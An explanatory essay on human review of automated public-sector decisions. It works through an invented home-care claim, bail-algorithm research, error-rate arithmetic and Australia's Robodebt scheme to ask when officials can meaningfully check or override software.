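# Human review of automated government decisions, and dependence on systems that officials cannot inspect

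## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a public decision?

Public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, a visa or a package of care, and whom to investigate for fraud. A decision about a person is automated when software determines all or part of the outcome. The software need not be artificial intelligence. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) includes both a simple eligibility rule for a pensioners' electricity grant and systems that learn from data. Agencies automate because programs are fast and cheap, and because they treat similar cases the same way, which overworked officials often fail to do.

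The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines an individual automated result, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Reviewers may lack that power in practice, or may not notice that a result is wrong. Their task is harder when the software belongs to a vendor (a company that supplies or runs a system for a public body) that keeps its workings secret even from the public body.

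Officials and suppliers often promise a "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Used loosely, it can cover almost any human presence in the process, even if that approval isn't required.

### A claim for home care, from application to appeal

Ruth Hale is an invented claimant, dealing with an invented agency and scoring table. She is 81, walks with a frame, has failing sight and lives in a house with a steep staircase between her bed and her bathroom. Her country's law entitles her to the home care she reasonably needs. That wording gives officials discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes based on a person's circumstances. To treat thousands of claims alike, the agency uses a program that calculates weekly hours of care from an assessment form.

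An assessor visits her and fills in the form, which scores five needs from 0 to 3. He gives her 2 for walking, 2 for sight, 2 for washing, 1 for managing her medicines and 0 for memory, and the program adds these up to 7. A total from 4 to 8 brings five hours of care a week, and 9 or more brings ten. The assessor thinks she needs ten, because a woman with a frame and failing sight cannot safely use those stairs alone. But the form doesn't ask about stairs, and the program scores each need separately, so the result is wrong even though every fact on the form is true. He could reach 9 only by recording something false, such as that she cannot walk or wash at all. If a person's only role is to enter the facts, they cannot honestly change the outcome.

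Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar position on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats a decision as automated under the GDPR, the main data protection law, when a person's only role was to supply the data or design the system. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that a machine still produced the result, no matter who chose the inputs.

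Next the claim reaches a caseworker, who must approve the result before the agency sends its letter, so the agency now has a human in the loop in the strict sense. If her screen offers only "approve" and "return for missing data", she can delay Mrs Hale's result of five hours but cannot change it to ten. To change it she needs an override, in which an official replaces the system's result with a different one. An agency can keep people in the process and still forbid the override that matters, as Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) did for aged-care assessors who wanted to change a person's ongoing home-support level.

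It can also grant an override that staff hardly dare to use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes such a case. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to the report, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Mrs Hale's caseworker might have time and permission and still click "approve" out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

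An official may have an override without discretion, or the reverse. If the statute fixed five hours for 7 points, nobody would have discretion, and an override could lawfully correct only a wrong fact or a wrong sum. Mrs Hale's statute refers to reasonable need, so the discretion exists in law. If the caseworker has no override, the agency has taken that discretion away from the caseworker through the design of a screen, without any change in the law.

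Suppose the agency drops the approval step to save time. Letters now go out automatically, while a supervisor watches the results come in and can stop any of them. Engineers call him a human on the loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual meaning of the term as a person who could intervene but need not. With hundreds of results a day, he depends on the program to flag odd ones. Mrs Hale's form has no gaps or contradictions that would raise a flag, and the program registers no uncertainty about it. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Even a program that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on.

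Once a month a quality team draws a sample of finished cases. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, the team leaves nine cases in ten unchecked. Sampling can still reveal patterns. If 400 claimants live with stairs like Mrs Hale's, about 40 of their files will reach the team, whereas a single caseworker might see two or three. But the files contain no information about stairs, so all 40 will appear to be in order unless somebody telephones the claimants. People who check samples, set the score bands or order a halt are sometimes said to be over the loop. Usage varies, but the phrase generally means that they have authority over the whole system and no duty to look at any one claim. The checklist includes a strong form of that authority, a "stop-the-line" power for operators to pause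 the entire system without fear of reprisal.

Mrs Hale receives her letter and appeals, which means asking someone with the power to replace the decision to consider it again. Her daughter writes to the appeals officer about the staircase, which was not in the file before. If the officer decides the claim afresh, she can award ten hours a week. If she only confirms the five scores and runs the program again, it will return 7 points and five hours, as before. In its account of UK law as of January 2026, Shoosmiths found it unsettled whether a claimant's right to human intervention means a new decision by a person or a re-run with inputs that a person has checked.

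A solely automated decision is one in which no person has a meaningful part before it takes effect. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that UK law now uses nearly the same words, "no meaningful human involvement", in provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026 (the DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025). By that test, only the caseworker can keep Mrs Hale's decision from being solely automated, and only if she examines the claim and can change the hours. The assessor acted before there was a result, the appeals officer acts after the letter has gone out, and the supervisor never opened the file. The ICO's draft also discounts ad hoc spot checks, because some decisions will not receive one. This kind of review therefore has to happen in the short time between the program producing a result and the agency applying it to the claimant.

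### Being in the loop and having control

Wilson and colleagues trace much of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In an information loop, such as when a colleague keeps someone in the loop, a person receives news but isn't expected to act on it. In a control loop, a term from engineering, a sensor reports to a controller, the controller instructs a motor, and the movement changes what the sensor reports next. An operator who joins this circuit can steer the machine. They argue that decisions about people have no such circuit, because facts arrive from many places and the result does not routinely travel back to them. The metaphor can therefore make an official whom the system only informs appear to control it. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, meaning language that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out what the person in it can actually do.

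Their paper is an argument about words, with no new measurements, and it probably goes a little far, since an appeal or a yearly reassessment does carry a result back to somebody with power over it, though it may come months late. But the questions they propose in place of the metaphor are good ones to ask an agency: who takes part, what that person can see, when she can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. The caseworker with two buttons steps in at the right moment, and the appeals officer who reads the daughter's letter and then re-runs the program has seen what she needed to see, but neither has any effect. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, adds that a reviewer needs intentions that fit the role. An official whose managers count only closed files may never use the powers the manual gives her.

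### What a reviewer can check

The power to change an automated decision is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell whether the decision is wrong. How she could tell depends on the kind of software used.

Mrs Hale's program follows fixed rules that people wrote in code, the sort that Sales describes as "if A, then B". With the scoring table, the caseworker can redo the sum by hand, compare each score with the assessor's notes, and compare the rule with the statute. This program fails the last check. Sales recounts a real failure of the same type, the *Johnson* case of 2020, about the British benefit Universal Credit. To suit automation, the regulations counted wages in the month of payment. A claimant whose payday moved because of a weekend or bank holiday could therefore have two salaries in one assessment period and lose much of that month's benefit. The Court of Appeal held the arrangement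 irrational. The software had applied the rule correctly, and the judges were able to read that rule.

Regulators disagree on whether every such program makes decisions. The EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules as making decisions. The ICO's draft is narrower and does not count a payment system that rejects a type of card, because the system only applies a choice the business made beforehand. A score that weighs an old woman's health looks more like a decision than rejecting a card does. But the draft's benefits example involves profiling, which is the automated evaluation or prediction of personal traits, and a plain sum of five numbers falls somewhere between the card system and profiling.

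The agency could instead replace its table with a model learned from data. Developers supply 50,000 past assessments and the hours each person received, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its predictions come close to those awards. No line in the model gives two points for failing sight. The caseworker can still check the facts that went in and change one answer to see whether the hours change, and a statistician can compare predictions with outcomes over thousands of claims. But the caseworker has no sum to redo for an individual claimant, and good average accuracy is weak evidence that the claimant's award is right. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) cautions that what is representative of a large part of the population may not hold for an individual. More seriously, if officials in the past gave too little to people with dangerous stairs, the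 model will repeat the shortfall and still score well for accuracy, because its developers measure accuracy against those same awards.

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, can write the analysis itself. It can turn the assessor's six pages of notes into a half-page summary, a recommended number of hours and a draft letter with reasons. The reasons read like an official's, but they may not describe how the model arrived at the number. If the notes mention the staircase and the summary omits it, a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot find the omission, however careful she is. She has to go back to the notes to find it, and then the tool saves her much less time.

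Some agencies may connect a language model to other programs, making it an agent that can request medical records, close a file or start a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and between a model's output and an agent's action. Anyone reviewing Mrs Hale's claim would need to know which of these their approval covers. A reviewer who approves only the final number has no say over which records the agent requested or failed to request.

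### Who owns and runs the system

Officials may be unable to see how a system works because it is complex or, as Sales points out, because it is secret. Secrecy can keep them from checking even a calculation that only adds five numbers.

In the simplest arrangement, the agency's programmers write the scoring table and run it on the agency's computers. Alternatively, a contractor builds the program and runs it on a cloud host's computers. If the product includes a language model, another company may have made that model. The agency has a contract with the contractor but perhaps none with the model's maker, which may release a new version without changing what the caseworker sees on screen. Data protection law assigns roles to some of these organisations. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, such as a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's behalf.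 Shoosmiths draw from EU case law the principle that an organisation cannot escape responsibility for an automated decision by subcontracting its technical parts, so the agency may have to answer for work that it did not do and cannot see.

How much of a system an agency can inspect depends partly on the terms of supply. A proprietary system is one whose code, model or data the vendor owns and may keep secret. Open-source software comes with code that anyone may read, run and change. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so an agency can run the model on its own machines and test it as often as it likes, but the maker often withholds the training data. The weights are a very long list of numbers, which the agency can use to repeat a result exactly but not to see why the model produced it.

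An audit is an independent examination of how a system works and what results it produces. A reviewer considers whether Mrs Hale should have five hours, while an auditor examines whether the program treats people with failing sight properly. An auditor can study results from the agency's records, but she can look inside a proprietary system only if the vendor consents or a contract or law requires access.

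Ownership matters to human review because a reviewer can correct a system only with information from outside it. An appeals officer raises five hours to ten because a letter mentions a staircase that she could not have learned about from her screen. Some errors do show on the screen, such as a total that does not match its parts, and she recognises them because she can do the arithmetic herself. She can also notice that a summary contradicts itself, but she cannot tell from the summary which half is true. The agency likewise needs information about the program that does not come from its vendor. If its only evidence is the vendor's own accuracy report, it knows roughly as much about the program as a caseworker learns about Mrs Hale from the words "7 points". If the vendor also withholds the scoring table, the caseworker can no longer redo the sum and has to rely on the assessor's notes and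 what Mrs Hale and her daughter tell her.

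## Should a person review each automated decision?

Suppose Mrs Hale's agency decides 10,000 home-care claims a year, and a caseworker needs half an hour to review each one properly by reading the assessor's notes, redoing the sum and telephoning the claimant if something looks odd. Reviewing every claim takes 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time staff. If 200 claims arrive each week but the agency has only enough reviewers to finish 180, a thousand claimants are waiting after fifty weeks. A new claimant then waits more than five weeks for an award that the program could have made on the first day and that the reviewer will usually leave unchanged.

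In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Huq (2020) argues against any general right to human review, partly because of its cost. He cites the judge Henry Friendly's point that every procedural safeguard uses limited resources, so eventually adding another costs far more than it is worth to the people it protects.

The savings can be smaller than they look. If Mrs Hale gets five hours of care, falls on her stairs and spends a month in hospital, the agency has only shifted the expense to somebody else's budget, and she has suffered as well. Delay is easier to address, because the agency can start the program's award at once and review it later. That works for a benefit, but a fraud accusation or a cut in someone's income would keep doing harm until a reviewer opened the file.

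### Consistency

Reviewers also differ from one another. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use that word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. They separate it from bias, which is the average error. If one squares each error, so that large ones count for more, the two parts add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose ten hours is the right award for women in Mrs Hale's position, and four officials give them 7, 9, 11 and 13. The officials' average is right, so their bias is zero, but their mean squared error is 5 (the average of 9, 1, 1 and 9). A program that gives all these women eight hours has no noise and a bias of two hours, so its mean squared error is 4. The program has the lower mean squared error even though it gives every woman two hours too few.

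Noise, or unwanted variation between decisions, matters most where agencies decide large numbers of cases. Sales points out that no immigration or welfare official can check her reasoning against all past decisions. American sentencing shows what can happen when people are allowed to depart from a rule. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. In studies that Huq cites, differences between judges then grew sharply. By one estimate they doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some researchers also found that racial disparities widened.

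But a program is consistent only about the facts it records. If Mrs Hale and a neighbour who lives in a bungalow have the same scores, the program gives both five hours, even though their cases differ. Officials vary partly because they notice such differences. To separate that variation from noise, we need a view of what the decision is for. Huq concedes that in sentencing, whether a disparity is unwarranted depends on why we punish.

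### Accuracy

The claim that formulas predict better than experts is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 such comparisons in health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

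In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why either a judge or a program can make the better prediction. The program uses only recorded facts. The judge can also use unrecorded ones, such as a defendant's remorse, but tiredness and striking but uninformative details add noise to her prediction. She predicts better than the program only if the unrecorded facts improve her accuracy more than the noise and her less effective use of the recorded facts reduce it.

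Meehl illustrated U with a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula predicts that he will go this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict better. Mrs Hale's staircase is the same kind of fact. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often. Huq cites two studies in which probation officers' overrides of a risk score made the predictions less accurate, and concludes that human review generally seems to increase error.

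Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found contrary evidence in a study of parole officers who could override the level of supervision that a risk score indicated. They used the random assignment of officers to parolees whose scores lay near the cut-off between two levels. When officers moved people up to closer supervision, reoffending consistently fell. This is good evidence that the overrides were useful, but weaker evidence that the officers predicted well, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending in almost anyone.

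A formula can outperform an expert and still not be good. Researchers often grade risk scores by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend or miss court as a higher risk than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, which means that they put roughly 27% to 36% of such pairs in the wrong order. Plain accuracy can make a tool look even better than it is. If 5% of people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will is right 95% of the time.

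### Two studies of bail

Researchers have tested these arguments mainly on bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on how likely the defendant seems to miss court or commit a crime if released. Courts record both events, so researchers can check these predictions.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges had at the hearing. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers then simulated a rule that released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. They defined crime mainly as failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. In the simulations,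 the rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Those figures depend on overcoming the selective-labels problem. Imagine that a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants. The program would also jail 30, but it would free ten people whom she jailed and jail ten whom she freed. Court records show how the ten she freed behaved, but not how the ten she jailed would have behaved, because people in jail cannot miss court or offend in the city. If the judge jailed them because of something she saw in the courtroom, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records makes the program look better than it is.

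Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this difficulty by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and use the program to select the riskiest for hypothetical jailing until the overall jailing rate matched a strict judge's. They could then compare the results with the strict judge's, because the data included every outcome they needed. However, the method can only test making lenient decisions stricter, and it can't assess decisions about defendants whom even lenient judges kept in jail.

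The New York simulation compared a program with judges working alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is closer to the question of review because it examines what happens when judges have a score and override it. The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The cases date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated the study.

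For each judge, the researchers compared the actual rate of pretrial misconduct with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. The share has to be the same because a judge who releases more defendants will see more misconduct, even if that judge is no worse at identifying who is risky. The researchers couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they estimated this by extrapolating from judges who had received similar defendants by chance and released more of them.

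Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Angelova and colleagues found that the strong judges, who beat the algorithm, were similar to the weak ones in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Weak judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence during pretrial release, they also jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable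 benefit. In a survey, the strong judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weak ones to demographic factors such as race.

Following the algorithm works better on average, but people's results vary, which supports letting some of them override it. An agency that could identify the best 10% of its officials would want them to review cases and might want everyone else to stop. Identifying them is hard because it takes years of outcomes for each official, and a benefits agency may have none. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reported a lower figure from Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. His figure does not contradict the 90%, because it is a minimum and he measured a different thing in a different city.

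Results in working courts have been less dramatic than either bail study might suggest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American bail score. Judges who received the score went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and where they disagreed, the score tended to be harsher. The trial had no group of defendants for whom the score alone decided, so it could not directly measure the effect of removing the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that comparisons between people and algorithms give mixed results, and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

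### What to predict, and what to compare

Even a perfect prediction may be of the wrong outcome. A New York judge might care more about violence than about a missed hearing, or might weigh racial inequality or the fact that a defendant would lose her job and her children's home if she spent a month in jail. A program that predicts only failure to appear ignores these concerns, and a judge who considers them will look inaccurate on that one measure. Kleinberg and colleagues considered this objection and found that their simulated rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and also narrow racial disparities. The objection is weaker against Angelova and colleagues, because the law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results held up under several definitions of misconduct.

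It has more force outside the criminal courts. No court record or hospital file lists "reasonable need" as an event. The agency could train a model to predict past awards, but the model would then copy past officials' decisions. If it predicted hospital admissions instead, a lonely woman who never falls would count as needing nothing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk partly because it offers a clear outcome to check against, which many legal questions lack. Setting the cut-off between "low" and "high" risk is also a choice about values, since a lower cut-off catches more true risks but also more harmless people. So although the bail studies are strong evidence about one kind of prediction, they are rather weak evidence about Mrs Hale's hours.

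None of this shows that officials do better. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that an algorithm does not have to be perfect, and that a public body should ask whether the program or its present staff will do the particular task better. They say government already runs on algorithms, in the brains of officials and in the procedures that connect them, and that these are arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones. Huq recounts that a machine-learning tool in Flint, Michigan, was highly effective at locating defective water pipes. The city stopped using it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to dig had a far lower success rate.

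Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human judgement is so bad that a machine must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. This is a fair warning about what a scorecard leaves out, but an agency still needs to know whether its own staff, with forty files to close by Friday, attend to those considerations. Coglianese and Lai's demand for a comparison is the better starting point, provided that it covers both the overworked caseworker and the program as the agency will really run it, with old data, a vendor's updates and a form that doesn't ask about stairs. Kleinberg and colleagues' study doesn't show how a program performs under those conditions, because it tested a simulated rule that no judge had to work with.

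### Reasons and exceptions

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was turned down for federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when, in the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's words, "one conscientious human being" looked into it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts to regulate government algorithms, and moving stories like Taylor's help explain why.

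Huq answers that Taylor's real complaint is against a faulty system. He thinks the state owes people a well-calibrated machine decision, by which he means at least that the tool meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. He also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality. (In statistics the term is narrower. Among people to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% do the thing predicted.) Huq limits his claim to tasks that suit machines, and excludes questions of cause, tasks with too little data, and decisions with an ethical component.

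A duty to give reasons can help a claimant find the mistake behind her five hours, and it may make the official think harder. Huq replies that governments do many things without giving reasons, from stopping people in the street to refusing to hear an appeal. He adds that people already supplied a program's reasons when they chose its data and goal. This is only partly true of a scoring table. Its designers may have had a good reason to give two points for failing sight, and an official can state it. But if they never thought about stairs, they had no reason for leaving them out, and Mrs Hale's daughter is asking about the stairs. A caseworker who had to answer her would discover the omission, but one who signed a letter that a language model drafted might miss it and give reasons that were not her own.

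Unforeseen cases are a stronger argument for human review. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes checking three things before applying such a rule to someone: how far it accounts for her individual circumstances, how uncertain its result is in her case, and how much harm a mistake would do. On that approach, a decision about a care package needs much more scrutiny than one about a parking permit, because a wrongful refusal would do more harm. Solove and Matsumi argue that when officials consider only what they can count, they change the decision itself. The question of whether someone needs help at home, for example, becomes whether she has nine points.

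Huq has several answers. The simplest is that under a closed rule, where a statute fixes the hours for each score, the staircase is legally irrelevant. He also argues that even a broad standard may settle into sub-rules once officials have applied it thousands of times. That may be so, but people made those sub-rules by deciding unusual cases, and if nobody decides such cases any more, the rules stay as they were when the agency bought the program. Huq accepts that human decisions can keep legal criteria open, though he thinks other institutions could do this instead. Mrs Hale's statute also refers to what she reasonably needs. Deciding what is reasonable is partly an ethical matter, so by Huq's own account a machine should perhaps not decide it alone.

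His point about net error is harder to meet. A reviewer can fix wrong results and can also spoil right ones. Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its correct results that she changes for the worse. After her review the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

and review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s. Suppose the program gets 3% of 10,000 claims wrong, or 300. A reviewer who catches half of them removes 150 errors. If she also spoils 2% of the 9,700 correct results, she adds 194, and the total rises to 344. To do any good she has to spoil fewer than about 1.5%. The better the program, the harder this becomes, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct results to damage.

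Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal would do less damage, but Huq doubts that it would eliminate the damage. He imagines undeserving claimants, the "Elizabeth Taylors", who appeal as readily as the deserving Catherine Taylors and sometimes win. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades and persuade fallible people to raise them. Where the budget is fixed, mistaken generosity harms others, because giving one person an hour of care they do not need leaves somebody else without it.

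Huq would put the effort into fixing the system by adding the missing feature, improving the data and auditing the results. For Mrs Hale, this means a question about stairs on next year's form. That is the right repair, but it comes a year late, and it depends on somebody knowing about the stairs. Auditors can learn such things by visiting people, but an agency is more likely to hear of them from a claimant who complains to an official willing to read her letter. Huq allows that individual reviews might help diagnose faults across a system. This is a larger concession than he makes it sound, because a fault like this one does not show up in the data.

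### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision does serious harm, people want to know who made it. A named reviewer gives the claimant someone to address. Unlike a program, the reviewer can be questioned in court or dismissed, and has a reason to be careful. Huq's approach would shift attention to the people who designed and approved the system. This is sensible if the claimant can find out who they were and they still work there.

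A reviewer may be responsible for a decision but have little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include an airliner crash and a nuclear accident, in which operators took much of the blame for failures of systems they only partly controlled. Mrs Hale's caseworker, with her two buttons, is in the same position. If newspapers report the case, the agency can truthfully say that a trained member of staff approved the award.

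Blame also affects what reviewers do. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to a judge who can point to a recommendation afterwards. If that is right, officials have this defense only when they follow the program, and the Polish advisers whose managers feared scrutiny of overrides were responding to the same incentive. Putting a person's name on every decision could then lead officials to agree with the program more often without thinking harder about each case.

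The argument from responsibility supports review only where the reviewer can actually change the result. It is fair to hold her responsible for a wrong score that she could have checked. The managers who adopted the scoring table are responsible for choosing it, and an agency that wants someone to answer for that choice should name one of them.

### Dignity

Sales takes an argument about dignity from *Osborne v Parole Board*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court case. Lord Reed explained that fair procedure respects people as responsible agents, who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them. On this view, Mrs Hale has a grievance if nobody hears her, even if five hours is right.

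Huq doubts that a human decision is more dignified than an automated one. In a busy welfare office, a stranger with power over the claimant may judge her in a few minutes, air her failings and perhaps dislike her. A program does none of this, and people who dread the interview might prefer a form. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. That goes too far, since claimants can also value a hearing as a chance to change someone's mind. But he is right that agencies should not assume claimants feel respected when they deal with officials.

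The argument also fits routine review badly. When a caseworker silently approves forty files a day, the forty claimants have no part in the decisions. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually centers on the professional who operates the system, when the important question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Dignity is thus a reason to let Mrs Hale talk to somebody who can change her hours. If the person at the desk can only apologise for the program, she still leaves with five hours and the meeting is another crumple zone.

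### Fifty officials and one program

Error rates also don't show who is affected by the errors. Suppose the agency must choose between fifty officials and one program to decide its 10,000 claims. Each official decides 200 claims and gets 5% of them wrong, independently of the others. The program gets only 3% wrong, but all of its mistakes affect people with dangerous stairs. Of the 400 claimants in that group, 300 get the wrong award, and the other 100 get the right one only because they reach 9 points through other needs.

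| | Fifty officials | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong awards among all 10,000 claimants | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong awards among the 400 with dangerous stairs | 20 (5%) | 300 (75%) |
| Wrong awards among the other 9,600 | 480 (5%) | 0 |
| Wrong awards left if all those affected appeal, to another official or to a re-run of the program | 25 | 300 |

The program harms 200 fewer people, but it takes a small risk away from 9,600 people and gives a very large one to 400 who are already frail. Somebody who only counts mistakes will still choose it. With the officials, Mrs Hale faces the same 5% risk as everyone else. If she is unlucky this year, another official will probably correct the mistake at her next assessment, and her chance of two wrong awards in a row is 1 in 400. The program gets her award wrong every year, and running it again on appeal changes nothing. The agency could explain the officials'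 mistakes to her as bad luck, but it would find it harder to explain why people like her should bear all the errors so that others bear none.

Huq agrees that errors raise serious concerns when they follow and reinforce lines of race or sex. But he argues that returning to human decisions doesn't solve the problem, because officials may distribute their mistakes just as unfairly and make more of them. This is a good objection to the example, which assumes that officials make their mistakes independently. Real officials learn from the same manual, fill in the same form and may share the same prejudices. If all fifty overlook stairs, they repeat the program's error and add random errors of their own.

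A program's errors can be easier to correct than officials' errors, provided somebody checks for them, because the program makes the same mistake each time. Suppose a quality team samples 1,000 of 10,000 finished claims and telephones every claimant. If the program decided the claims, the team finds about 30 wrong awards, all in homes with dangerous stairs. Only about one of those 30 homes would have dangerous stairs if stairs had nothing to do with the errors, so the cause is obvious. The agency can add a question about stairs to the form, ask existing claimants the same question and recalculate every award. If officials decided the claims, the team finds about 50 wrong awards with nothing in common. To correct the other 450, it would have to reopen the remaining 9,000 files, and officials would make 500 new mistakes the next year. But if nobody checks, the program repeats its error indefinitely,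 as Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one false assumption about income across hundreds of thousands of people.

The pattern also affects which claims are worth reviewing. If the reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct results examines all 10,000 claims, 344 awards will be wrong, more than if nobody reviewed them. If she examines only the 400 people with dangerous stairs, she corrects 150 awards and wrongly changes two, so 152 remain wrong, and the work takes 200 hours instead of 5,000. The agency can do this only once it knows that stairs matter. Until then, it would do better to have its reviewers spend some of their time on claims picked at random, with a telephone call for each.

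## What happened where agencies removed human review?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare. Working-age benefits in Australia depend on a claimant's income in each fortnight, but the scheme falsely assumed that people earn their wages evenly through the year. The welfare agency compared the income claimants had reported with the yearly totals employers had sent to the tax office, and treated a higher yearly total as a sign of overpayment.

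### How Robodebt produced a false debt

Daniel, an invented claimant, works from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of A$26,000. He loses the job at New Year and draws a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, correctly reporting that he earns nothing. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight. (The real rates were more complicated.) Daniel receives 13 × A$600, or A$7,800, and owes nothing.

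The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats him as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no job. On that income his benefit would have been

600 − 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$90 a fortnight

or A$1,170 over the half-year. The program subtracts this from the A$7,800 he received and bills him for A$6,630. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who claim benefits for part of a year have usually just lost one.

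Before the scheme, officials also started from a mismatch with the tax records, but they treated it as a reason to investigate. They asked the claimant for payslips and could ask the employer too. An official who looked at Daniel's payslips would have closed his case in minutes. Officials handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. Once the online system was running in 2016, the agency sent that many letters in a week. Claimants had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old, and if they didn't reply, the program used the average.

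A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that removing people from the process had been a key factor in the harm the scheme did. She also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way would not comply with the law. Keeping staff in the process would not have fixed the problem on its own, because an officer instructed to treat an average as proof would send Daniel the same bill as the program. In 2015 and 2016, before the online system started, compliance officers ran a manual version that also used averages.

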